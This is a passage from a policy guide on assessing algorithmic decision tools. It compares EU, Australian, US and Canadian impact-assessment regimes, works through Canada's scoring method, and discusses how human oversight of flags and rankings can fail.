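The supplier's description of the tool is a poor basis for any of these judgements. The table lists what an assessor should find out and what the answers would be for the ranking tool.

| What to find out | In the ranking example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What the output contains | A score and a rank for each named applicant | An evaluation of an individual normally defeats the AI Act exemption |
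| Which cases nobody examines | 360 of 400 | Article 22 may apply to these even if it doesn't apply to the rest |
| How closely results follow the output | Interview rates for each band of scores | Under SCHUFA, the score may itself be the decision |
| Whether the reviewer can change the result, and has done so | The recruiter's time and authority, and examples of low-ranked people she interviewed | Human involvement has to be effective |
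| When the person first suffers a loss | At the rejection email, before any interview | A later review doesn't cure an earlier automated decision |
| What feeds the tool and what uses its output | A CV reader before it, an interview scheduler after it | The parts may count as a single system |
| What the supplier promises, and to whom | The brochure, manual and contract | These determine the tool's intended purpose under the AI Act |

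A supplier that relies on the AI Act exemption must record its reasons before putting the tool on the market and register the tool in an EU database. The European Commission encourages buyers to check the database. An assessor should also ask for the written reasons, because they show which of the four conditions the supplier relies on and why it thinks the tool doesn't profile anyone.

The absence of complaints is weak evidence that a tool only advises. The rejected applicants don't know that nobody read their applications, and many may not know that the company used a ranking tool.

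Several of the facts in the table don't exist until people use the tool, but the decision whether to assess it usually has to come earlier. Under the AI Act, the supplier must classify its product before selling it, when it can't know how a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon will use it. The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly decision-makers draw on a score, which may become clear only after many applicants have been refused. Canada's test avoids this problem when deciding whether a tool needs assessment, but a department must still estimate the tool's impact before launch.

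The Commission's draft partly avoids this problem by inferring influence from the type of output. This is sensible, because a recommendation about a particular person is more likely to affect a decision than a reformatted document. But the inference will sometimes be wrong. Recruiters may ignore a ranking they distrust, or depend heavily on a search tool that counts as preparatory. A mistaken exemption may also be hard to discover, because exempt systems are not subject to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic record-keeping. There may therefore be no records showing how much influence the system had.

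An assessor should therefore treat the claim that a tool "only advises" as a prediction and, before launch, write down what they expect to see if it is true. If the ranking tool only advises, the recruiter will sometimes interview people from outside the top 40 and sometimes turn down people near the top for reasons she can give. The company should keep the records needed to check this, even if the law doesn't require them, and review them after the first few rounds of hiring.

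## Choosing a form of impact assessment

An organisation that has decided to assess a tool must choose a method, unless the law requires a particular one. The benefits agency that flags claims for fraud will probably have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the EU AI Act. The logistics company that ranks job applicants won't, even though its tool is high-risk, because the Act places this duty mainly on public bodies. The company can choose from several voluntary methods.

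The choice matters because some forms of assessment lead assessors to check whether people still use their own judgement, while others only have assessors record that a person is involved.

### Where impact assessments came from

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must write a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects, and of the alternatives, before going ahead. The agency may still build a dam even if the statement shows that it will destroy a fishery. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but doesn't prohibit unwise ones. The hope is that officials will sometimes change a plan if they have to describe the damage in writing and let opponents read the description.

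Lawmakers borrowed impact assessment for privacy law. Since 2002, US federal agencies have had to assess the privacy effects of new computer systems that handle personal information. Since 2018, the GDPR has required a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the organisation can't reduce a high risk, it has to consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the planned use.

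The AI Now Institute, a research centre then based at New York University, adapted the method for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). It proposed that agencies assess their own automated decision systems, tell the public about each system before acquiring it, and invite comments. It also proposed letting outside researchers examine the systems over time and letting people challenge inadequate assessments. The institute didn't think self-assessment would work alone, but later instruments have mostly kept the self-assessment and dropped the outside scrutiny. None of the eight compared below gives outside researchers a right to examine a system.

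### Eight instruments side by side

Three of the eight forms are compulsory for some organisations: Australia's assessment for federal agencies, the US federal rules on "high-impact" AI, and the FRIA. The other five are voluntary unless a contract or an organisation's own policy requires them.

One form of impact assessment is ALTAI, the expert group's checklist from 2020. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 for judging risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. IAMA is a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. Utrecht University developed it in 2021 and has since revised it for the Dutch interior ministry, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, by Loi, Mätzener and colleagues, sets out a tool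 for public authorities from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard with guidance for any organisation assessing an AI system's effects on people and society.

| Instrument | Who has to use it | When | Published? | Can it stop a project? | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Nobody | At any stage | No duty | No | Whether the organisation has "any procedure" against over-reliance and effects on autonomy |
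| FRIA | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Public authorities register a summary | Not by itself; an authority receives the results | "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures" |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | From planning onwards, with regular reviews | No duty | No, though it may lead an organisation to conclude that AI is the wrong solution | Risks to human rights, with individual autonomy among the convention's principles |
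| IAMA | Nobody, but it can help Dutch public bodies meet the FRIA duty | Best before the organisation commits itself | Left to the organisation | The organisation decides | What part people play in decisions that use the output |
| AlgorithmWatch's tool | Nobody | When an authority plans to deploy a system | A transparency report, if the first stage calls for one | No | Autonomy is one of four guiding principles |
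| Australia's assessment | Federal agencies, for uses within the policy's scope | Start at design and finish before deployment | Optional for each use | Yes, until the agency has finished it and applied the agreed measures | Whether the system "supports human judgement as intended" |
| US federal rules | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Before deployment, with periodic updates | Inventories and waivers, but not the assessment itself | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
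| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Throughout the system's life | Left to the organisation | Only if the organisation's own rules say so | Effects on people; the organisation picks its own tests |

### What the EU requires

The FRIA duty falls on "deployers", the organisations that use a system. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an online edition of Article 27, lists six things that a deployer has to cover. For the benefits agency they would be roughly these:

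- the process in which it will use the system, including the point at which officers see the flag
- how long and how often it intends to use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected, such as claimants and their children
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the supplier has disclosed
- how it will carry out human oversight, following the supplier's instructions
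- what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how claimants can complain

The agency could easily satisfy the item on oversight by writing that an officer reads every flagged claim and can override the flag. That would be true even of the officer who took two missing payslips for concealment. The item on risks is more useful, since the agency could record there that officers may refuse honest claims because they read flagged files with suspicion, and explain what it will do about this. Article 27 doesn't explicitly require such an entry, so an assessor should press for one.

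A bad FRIA result doesn't stop the agency from using the system. The agency has to notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but it doesn't need to wait for permission. The FRIA is weaker here than a data protection impact assessment. Public authorities also have to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Most of the database is public, but police and migration authorities use a closed section.

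The duty is also poorly suited to gradual changes. It applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment only if it considers that one of the six items has changed. Officers may trust the flag a little more each month without anyone noticing a change in any of the six items.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It kept the FRIA but delayed the duties for the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, including benefits, credit and recruitment, to 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

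The wait can be longer for a tool already in use. The high-risk rules generally apply to a system put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The benefits agency may therefore have until 2030, and a bank that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged may never have to do a FRIA. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European digital rights groups, objects that the delay gives suppliers a reason to sell before the deadline.

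The regulation also changed how the FRIA relates to the data protection assessment. In the earlier text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the FRIA "shall complement" a data protection assessment that already meets some of the same obligations. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the FRIA, which saves work where the two overlap. EDRi fears that organisations will treat the data protection assessment as a complete substitute. It points out that most data protection assessments concentrate on data security, and that automation and system design can harm people's rights in ways largely unrelated to personal data.

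Interference is one such harm. The agency might store its claimants' data securely, use it lawfully and keep it accurate, and still show officers the flag before the file. An assessor who finds a cross-reference in the oversight or risk section should check whether the passage it points to discusses how officers decide.

The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, has to produce a questionnaire template for the FRIA, possibly with an automated tool. Deployers have to submit the completed template when they notify the authority, but the Office appears not to have published one yet. In June 2026 EDRi was still counting on the template to clarify the link with data protection assessments, and the Future of Privacy Forum mentioned no FRIA template when it reviewed the Commission's guidance after the amendments came out. In 2025 FRA had called for clear and consistent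 guidance on these assessments.

The wording of the template will probably shape most FRIAs. If the oversight box only requires a description of the measures, most agencies will provide only that. Adding a question, such as how the agency knows that officers catch wrong flags, would make the box much harder to fill in without evidence.

The amendments also require organisations only to take measures that support "AI literacy" among staff, rather than to ensure that it is sufficient. EDRi argues that this could leave people less able to challenge outputs in areas such as welfare. The concern is reasonable, but the Act still separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

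### What Australian agencies have to do

Australian federal agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing new uses of AI covered by the government's policy, and until 30 April 2027 for existing uses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the policy. The policy's scope includes AI that will "materially influence" administrative decisions, so it can apply even when an officer makes the final decision.

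The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* tells agencies to start the assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply the agreed measures before deployment. If an agency rates a use as high-risk, a board or senior executive must govern it. Once the agency decides to deploy that use, it must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months. A yearly review is more likely than a single assessment before launch to detect changes in officers' habits.

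The assessment has two stages. In the first, an agency describes its use of AI, the purpose and the non-AI alternatives, and rates the risks. If it rates every risk as low, an approving officer can end the assessment there. Otherwise the agency goes on to the full assessment, which covers fairness, reliability, privacy and the ability to challenge decisions.

This structure can lead an agency to miss interference, because the guidance on over-reliance is in the second stage. An agency that assumes its officers will catch the tool's mistakes may rate the risk as low and never reach the questions that would test that assumption. An assessor should therefore rate the risks in the first stage as if officers followed every output. If the result would be serious, the agency needs to do the full assessment.

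Outsiders may see little of this work. Every agency covered by the policy must publish a general statement about its use of AI, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) only suggests publishing details of each use "where appropriate". It also lists reasons not to, such as a higher risk of fraud. A benefits agency could easily cite that risk and say nothing about its fraud flags.

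### What US agencies have to do

The current federal rules come from M-25-21, a memorandum the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraud in government services is high-impact. Human oversight doesn't exempt a system. An agency could still argue that the officer's own reading of the file, not the flag, is the principal basis for the decision, but an official would have to put that in writing.

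Before deployment, the agency has to document seven things:

1. the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
2. the quality of the data and the model's suitability
3. the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
4. a schedule for reassessment
5. the costs
6. the findings of an independent reviewer
7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The reviewer works for the same agency but can't have helped develop the system. The person who signs has to see the reviewer's comments first. This is a weaker safeguard than AI Now's outside researchers, but it means a named official can't later claim that nobody had raised the problem.

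OMB also requires agencies to stop using AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices, which include the impact assessment, testing, monitoring, training and a way to appeal. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Earlier rules also allowed waivers, but agencies now have to disclose them publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

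The deadline for existing systems was 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies how they had met it. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Homeland Security and Justice were among the departments that had posted no update.

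Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot uses out of the high-impact category, which exempted them from the requirements. This may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But a duty to stop using a system gives agencies a reason to reclassify one they want to keep. An assessor who finds that a tool was recently moved to a lower category should ask what changed in how people use it.

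Assessing a system too late can also weaken the power to stop it. The Federation of American Scientists found that US agencies and their suppliers have trouble telling when in a purchase the assessment should happen. If the benefits agency assesses its fraud tool after signing a five-year contract, managers will find it much harder to conclude that they shouldn't use it. AI Now wanted the public to hear about a system before the agency acquired it, and that is still the better rule.

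### Whether oversight exists and whether it works

The wording of a question largely determines what evidence an organisation has to produce. With a single training slide, an organisation could answer "yes" to ALTAI's question about "any procedure" against over-reliance. Article 27 requires more detail, a "description of the implementation of human oversight measures", but an accurate description of useless measures would still meet it. In an early draft of the Australian tool, which agencies piloted in 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency's *5. Reliability and safety* asked whether agencies had established "clear processes for human intervention". All three concern whether oversight exists.

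OMB goes somewhat further. Agencies have to provide oversight that is "suitable for high-impact use cases", so in theory an agency could have oversight and still not meet the requirement. They also have to train and assess the people who operate the system. But OMB doesn't explain how to tell whether oversight is suitable. Elsewhere, the memorandum comes close to describing interference, because it includes risks from AI whether or not the people involved know "how or to what extent the AI influenced" a decision. None of the seven items in the assessment covers this directly, but an assessor can raise it under possible effects.

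The current Australian guidance is the clearest of the eight about whether oversight works. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to focus on "validating whether the system supports human judgement as intended". Agencies should talk to users, review users' behaviour and patterns of decisions, and confirm that safeguards against over-reliance "are effective". To do this, an agency would have to look at what officers do with flags, not just at its policy documents.

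Even so, this guidance covers what agencies should do and includes no measure of reliance and no pass mark. Some of the safeguards it suggests also need testing. For instance, it recommends that a system offer several options instead of a single outcome, so that users have to think, but an officer who picks from three suggested outcomes may never consider a fourth.

The voluntary methods vary. The 2021 version of IAMA has participants discuss what part people play in decisions based on the system's output and how the organisation equips them to decide responsibly. This discussion can examine whether oversight works, but it can also be brief and cover only job titles. Loi and colleagues list autonomy among the principles behind AlgorithmWatch's questions, alongside harm prevention, justice and fairness, and beneficence. The tool's first stage sorts systems by whether they need extra transparency,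 and the second is a full transparency report. This is a sensible way to decide what the public should know, but disclosure won't reveal interference that the authority has never looked for.

An assessor who has to use a weak form can strengthen it by asking for one piece of evidence for each answer. For a question about whether officers can override the flag, the assessor can ask for the last ten overrides and the officers' reasons. For a question about whether officers have had training, the assessor can ask how many wrong flags they spotted in a test afterwards. An organisation that can't provide this evidence learns that it has been assuming its oversight works.

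### Questionnaire, workshop or rights analysis

A questionnaire is the cheapest form. An agency with 60 AI tools can send the same questions to every team, compare the answers and decide where to look more closely. Some questionnaires also produce a score, as Canada's does for federal departments. Repeating the questions a year later shows which answers have changed. But one person can fill in the whole form at a desk, often the project manager, who wants the project to go ahead. A questionnaire also covers only what its designers thought of. For example, ALTAI doesn't require teams to mention that officers see the flag before the file, though a good team would.

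In a deliberative workshop, people with different jobs work through the questions together. Digital Government describes IAMA as a tool for dialogue and decision-making, "not to serve as a simple checklist". In the 2021 version, participants discuss why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, how people will use the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. The 2026 revision simplified the tool and moved the guidance into a separate document. It also marked the questions that correspond to Article 27, so Dutch public bodies can prepare for the FRIA without waiting for the EU template.

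Suppose the benefits agency holds such a workshop. The data scientist explains that the flag is right about seven times in ten. A caseworker says she had assumed it was nearly always right, and that her manager questions every flagged claim she approves. A questionnaire would probably have missed both facts, because neither person knew that the other lacked the information. This is the strongest argument for using a workshop to find interference.

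Workshops take hours of several people's time, and their results are hard to compare across tools. The results also depend on who attends and who feels free to speak. The caseworker may say nothing about her manager if he is sitting beside her. The agency could let front-line staff meet separately first and have someone from outside the project lead the discussion. Claimants or their advisers should take part too, since they may know things about refused claims that nobody in the agency does.

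In a rights analysis, the assessor starts from the people whom decisions affect and asks which of their rights a system could harm, how badly and for how many people, and whether the aim justifies the harm. HUDERIA, for example, begins with an analysis of the system and its context, which can help an organisation decide whether AI is suitable. The organisation then consults the people affected, grades each risk by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to reduce the risks. The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires the states that join it to have a framework for managing such risks, but they don't have to use HUDERIA.

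This form is the best of the three for deciding whether an agency should use a tool at all. In the benefits case, a wrongly refused family might lose its home, which is serious and hard to reverse. The agency would have to show that the flags help it find fraud and that no less harmful method would do. Random checks might catch slightly less fraud but avoid making officers suspicious of particular claimants. A manager filling in a questionnaire about the flagging tool might never compare it with random checks.

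But a rights analysis can miss interference with the officer's judgement, because the rights at stake are mainly the claimant's. Assessors consider such interference only as a possible cause of harm, and a lawyer who doesn't know how officers work may not think of it. Rights analysis also needs legal expertise, and two competent assessors may disagree about whether a harm is proportionate.

For a tool that could seriously harm people, it is best to combine the three, starting with the workshop. The benefits agency could hold one before signing a contract, to find out where the flag might distort decisions. It could then use a rights analysis to decide whether the worst of those harms are acceptable, and complete the official form last, as a record. If the agency starts with the form, people will tend to discuss only what the form covers.

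The logistics company has less money and fewer legal duties, but it probably has to do a data protection impact assessment anyway because of how it profiles job applicants. The cheapest good option is to add a section on how recruiters use the scores, with questions taken from ALTAI, which is free. ISO/IEC 42005 would give the company a fuller structure, including who should approve the assessment and when to repeat it. But the standard is guidance, so following it doesn't earn a certificate. A customer who hears that the company "follows ISO/IEC 42005" should ask to see the assessment, especially its findings on the 360 applications that nobody opened.

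## Scoring an assessment and judging what it shows

Canadian federal departments must complete the government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score, which places the system at one of four levels. The level determines which safeguards the system needs, including whether a person has to make the final decision.

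An early version of the questionnaire had around 57 questions and took 35 minutes, by the estimate in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. The current guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dates from May 2026 and lists 106 questions. Of these, 65 measure risk and 41 measure mitigation, meaning what the department does to reduce the risk. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the second completed version.

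### Working out the level

Suppose a Canadian department plans to use a system to flag housing benefit claims for possible fraud. Officers will see each flag and make the final decision. The table shows the maximum score for each area of risk and an invented score for this system.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
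| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 |

The raw score of 96 is 56.8% of 169. Level I covers 0% to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75% and Level IV 76% to 100%, so the flag starts at Level III, "high impact".

The department then adds up its mitigation points, out of a possible 77. If it has at least 80% of them (62 points), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The flag's score then falls by 14.4 points to 81.6, or 48.3%, which is Level II, "moderate impact".

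With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction and the flag would stay at Level III, so a single answer can change the level. The deduction moves any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 down from Level III to Level II, and any system scoring from 129 to 149 down from Level IV to Level III.

The deduction also doesn't depend on which measures earned the points. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 and get the full deduction. Good data security can also help offset a risk unrelated to data, such as officers reading flagged claims with suspicion.

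The Secretariat says that putting safeguards in place doesn't change a system's level, but this refers only to the safeguards that the level itself requires. Measures that the department reports in the questionnaire do count toward the level, and a department can get a new level by completing a new assessment.

### What the lower level changes

An appendix to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets the duties for each level. The table summarises four of these duties, as given in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Some section numbers have changed since, so an assessor should check the wording in force.

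| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision, and people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | Same as Level I | Also how the system works technically, with repeat training | Same as Level III |
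| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The rule that a person must decide at the top two levels was already in the April 2023 version of the directive, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

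The drop from Level III to Level II matters a great deal for a system that could work without people. The department would no longer be barred from letting the software refuse a claim, as long as people checked the system's quality and could override it.

The drop is harder to notice for the fraud flag because officers still make every decision. But the department no longer has to define their role, have them review each flag for accuracy, or repeat their training, and a less senior official can approve the system. If the department later wanted the software to refuse some claims by itself, it would have to update the assessment, but the appendix would not prevent the change if the system stayed at Level II.

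Some of the mitigation points come from logging overrides and from training staff about automation bias. So a department can use measures that protect human judgement to reach a level where the directive no longer requires a human to decide. It would be safer to base the human involvement requirement on the raw score and let the deduction relax other duties. An assessor can't change the rule but can report the percentages before and after the deduction, 56.8% and 48.3%, and say which duties depend on the difference.

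Two useful duties still apply after the drop. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit must get an explanation that covers how officers used the system's output. At every level, the department must document overrides and complaints and use them to find and correct problems, so an assessor can ask to see these records for any system.

### How the score treats human judgement

The type of decision is worth at most 8 of the 169 points, less than 5%. A system for housing benefits and one for commercial fishing licences can differ by at most 8 points on that question, though other questions may separate them further. Data is worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the whole impact area.

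The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has a single question on a decision's effects on the "equality, dignity, privacy, and autonomy of individuals", with four possible answers from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". A department that has worked hard on privacy may choose a low rating without thinking much about the other three. The question also concerns the people whom a decision affects, so it doesn't cover an officer who defers to the system's flag. The department has to explain its rating in writing, and an assessor should ask for a separate explanation for each of the four interests.

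The Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, this benefits departments that know less. One that has never studied what happens to families it wrongly refuses could record "little to no impact" and score lower than one that has studied it and found serious harm. On the mitigation questions, the rule is stricter, because a lower score makes the deduction harder to get.

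An assessor can test how much this matters by changing every unknown risk answer to its highest-scoring option and recalculating the score. In the worked example, six extra risk points would be enough to reach Level III, because the raw score would be 102 and the result after the deduction would be 51.3%.

Several questions concern the officer's part in a decision. The department has to say whether the system decides alone or supports an officer, and whether its task requires judgement or discretion. The department also has to say whether it logs overrides, collects feedback from the system's users and trains people about automation bias. But the number of overrides doesn't affect the score, and no question covers how often officers follow an incorrect flag.

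### What one published assessment left out

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a system to sort temporary visa applications from people abroad. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied the system's published assessment, an expert review of the model, and what applicants wrote about the visa process on Reddit.

The system sorts applications by complexity and approves some people's eligibility automatically. Officers make every refusal and the final decision on each application, and IRCC says they don't see the rules or the system's analysis. Withholding this information is a sensible protection against interference, because officers can't anchor on a score they don't see, but it may not be complete. An officer who knows that the system approves simple cases could guess that the remaining ones look worse, and the assessment provides no evidence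 on whether this happens.

IRCC placed the system at Level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". IRCC's reasons were that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive decisions, and follows the law. These reasons are mostly about what the system does, with little about what happens to an applicant who ends up in a slower queue.

Much detail is missing because only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. IRCC reported that it had procedures for testing bias and logging overrides, but many of the supporting documents were not public. It also said little about which applicant information the system used or how it defined complexity.

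The expert review doesn't fill the gap, because the National Research Council, a government research body, mainly examined how IRCC had built its model and looked less closely at how officers decided. According to the record for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the review dates from 2018, a year before the directive took effect, and doesn't cover everything in the directive. IRCC released the assessment in January 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

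On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the rules from one another's experience. One person said a friend had been refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, and the refusal letter listed insufficient finances as a reason. Others compared waiting times as a job offer or a baby's due date approached.

These posts are good evidence that the published documents didn't help applicants understand the decisions on their applications, but poor evidence about the sorting system itself. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, only about 5% of the posts were in the groups specific to these visas, and an applicant can't tell whether the software, an officer or a general backlog caused a delay. The posts do show a harm that the assessment hardly covered, which is that waiting can hurt people even if they eventually get a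 visa.

### How many systems have an assessment

The scoring method matters only if departments use it. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 assessments published by August 2024. *AI Governance on the Ground*, from the same organisation, reports that nearly half of them were for IRCC's systems.

In November 2025 the government released its first AI Register, a public list of systems that departments use or are developing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal organisations. About 86% of the systems were for government employees. The entries described what the systems could do and how much time they would save, but rarely explained how staff learned to interpret the output or recognise its failures. Few mentioned a completed impact assessment. The paper also cites a separate count by a centre at Western University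 in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment.

The 4% is not a compliance rate. Many government tools translate documents, transcribe meetings or search legal databases, and may not support decisions about individuals. Others are still in development. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing which tools the directive covers, and the register doesn't provide enough information to determine that.

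The register's lack of information about training and discretion is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The OECD describes the register as an early version that the government assembled from existing sources, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. A department may train its staff well and have had no reason to mention it in those documents. Das and colleagues studied what the government disclosed and didn't observe anyone at work.

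Still, some gaps are hard to excuse. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool ranks possible matches and flags travellers as high-risk, using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so an outsider can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or officers have to act on it.

Chinook, a tool that IRCC uses to condense visa files into short summaries, isn't on the register under that name. IRCC says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. This may be right, but immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on the summaries without reading the full application. A summary can interfere with a decision whether or not the software counts as AI, so an assessor should start from what officers read and include tools that aren't on the register.

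### The case against impact assessments

The most obvious weakness is that the organisation that wants the system also rates its risks. Canada addresses this with peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that projects at Level II or above need an expert to examine the assessment and its supporting documents, and that the department must publish the review or a summary. But the expert can be a contractor. Level I systems need no review, so a department that wrongly places a system at Level I also avoids the check most likely to catch the mistake.

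Critics also say that assessments come too late. Canada does better than most because departments have to start at the design phase. However, they don't have to publish until just before launch, when the design is hard to change. The first assessment, which could still change the design, can remain internal. In a review of the directive, the Government of Canada (2023) proposed making departments release their assessments before launch, and *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that this became a requirement only that year.

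Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors construct "impacts" to evaluate a system, and that these can differ greatly from the harms people suffer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of a company that limits the gap in its face recognition model's accuracy between young Black women and older white men to 10%. The company can measure this gap and meet its target, but the measurement doesn't include the distress of a woman the system repeatedly fails to recognise, or the money she loses as a result.

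The same thing can happen when a department assesses interference. If it counts only completed training courses, its result can improve every year without any change in how officers decide. This criticism is more serious than the one about self-assessment, because an independent assessor who counts the wrong thing will also miss the problem.

Assessment can become a formality too. The people who know most about a system usually work for its developer or owner, so outsiders depend on them to answer honestly and in detail. An organisation under pressure to launch has good reason to write answers that nobody could fault but that commit it to nothing. Das and colleagues warn that public registers can fail similarly, offering "visibility without contestability". A claimant may learn from a register that a system exists but have no way to question what it did in her case.

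More questions won't necessarily fix this. Canada's questionnaire has nearly doubled in length, and the longer version covers overrides and automation bias. But most of the safeguard questions have yes-or-no answers, and a department gets used to a long form as easily as a short one. Who does the assessment may be a better sign of its quality. The World Privacy Forum reports that IT departments often ran the early Canadian assessments, and that officials saw improvements once legal and subject experts took part.

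### What a written record makes possible

Defenders of impact assessments accept many of these criticisms but think the record is worth having. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on a trial with Britain's National Health Service and calls assessments an important step from principles to practice. The institute helped run the trial, so it isn't neutral, but its claim is modest and the Canadian evidence gives it some support.

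An assessment makes an organisation write down choices it might otherwise never have to explain. In the review of the visa system, the National Research Council recommended trying more complex models. IRCC replied that it was keeping its decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, because the alternatives were harder to explain. If IRCC later switches to a model that nobody can interpret, a lawyer or journalist can point to that answer and ask what changed.

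Published assessments have already helped outsiders. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) describes an immigration lawyer who uses them to understand the systems that affect her clients. Das and colleagues could challenge the visa system's "little to no impact" rating only because IRCC had published it. Precise criticism of Chinook is harder because the register has no entry for it under that name.

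This is a good argument for publishing assessments, but a weaker one for doing assessments that stay unpublished. It also depends on someone having the time and power to act on the findings. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) lists redress among the ten components of an assessment process, which seems right, because a refused claimant gains little from an accurate description of the flag if she can't use it to get the decision reconsidered.

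The defence also works only if the answers are specific enough to turn out wrong. A challenger can test "we expect officers to reject at least one flag in ten", but has almost nothing to test in "officers retain full discretion".

### Signs of a poor assessment

The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, written for peer reviewers, starts with whether the department answered every question accurately and whether its documents support the answers. It then covers discrepancies that suggest a different level. A reader without access to the documents can still spot several warning signs in the published assessment.

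- No one is clearly responsible for it. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), for a system that sorts work permit applications, gives the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A". The 2025 questionnaire also asks for the name of the responsible assistant deputy minister.
- The final score is just below a threshold. If a deduction got it there, work out the level without the deduction and compare the duties.
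- The lowest rating appears again and again with no evidence behind it. Some of these answers may mean "we don't know".
- The reasons for a low rating describe the system's limited role. "It only sorts applications" doesn't explain what happens to the people it sorts last.
- The safeguards depend on documents that outsiders can't see. There may be a good reason for keeping them private, but a summary of the results should still be possible.
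- The expert review is older than the current system, or covers only the model. Such a review can't show that officers use the output well.
- The department consulted lawyers, data specialists and other departments, but no claimants and none of the officers who will see the flag.
- The assessment hasn't changed since launch, although the department now uses the system for more cases or in a different way. Canadian departments have to review theirs on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.
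- The section on human involvement has no override figures. This is unavoidable before launch, but in an update two years later it suggests that nobody has looked.

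## Tracing how an output changes a decision

To find out how an output affects a decision, an assessor has to follow some real cases. From these, the assessor draws up a decision map, which lists every step from a case's arrival to the final signature and marks each point where the output could change what someone does.

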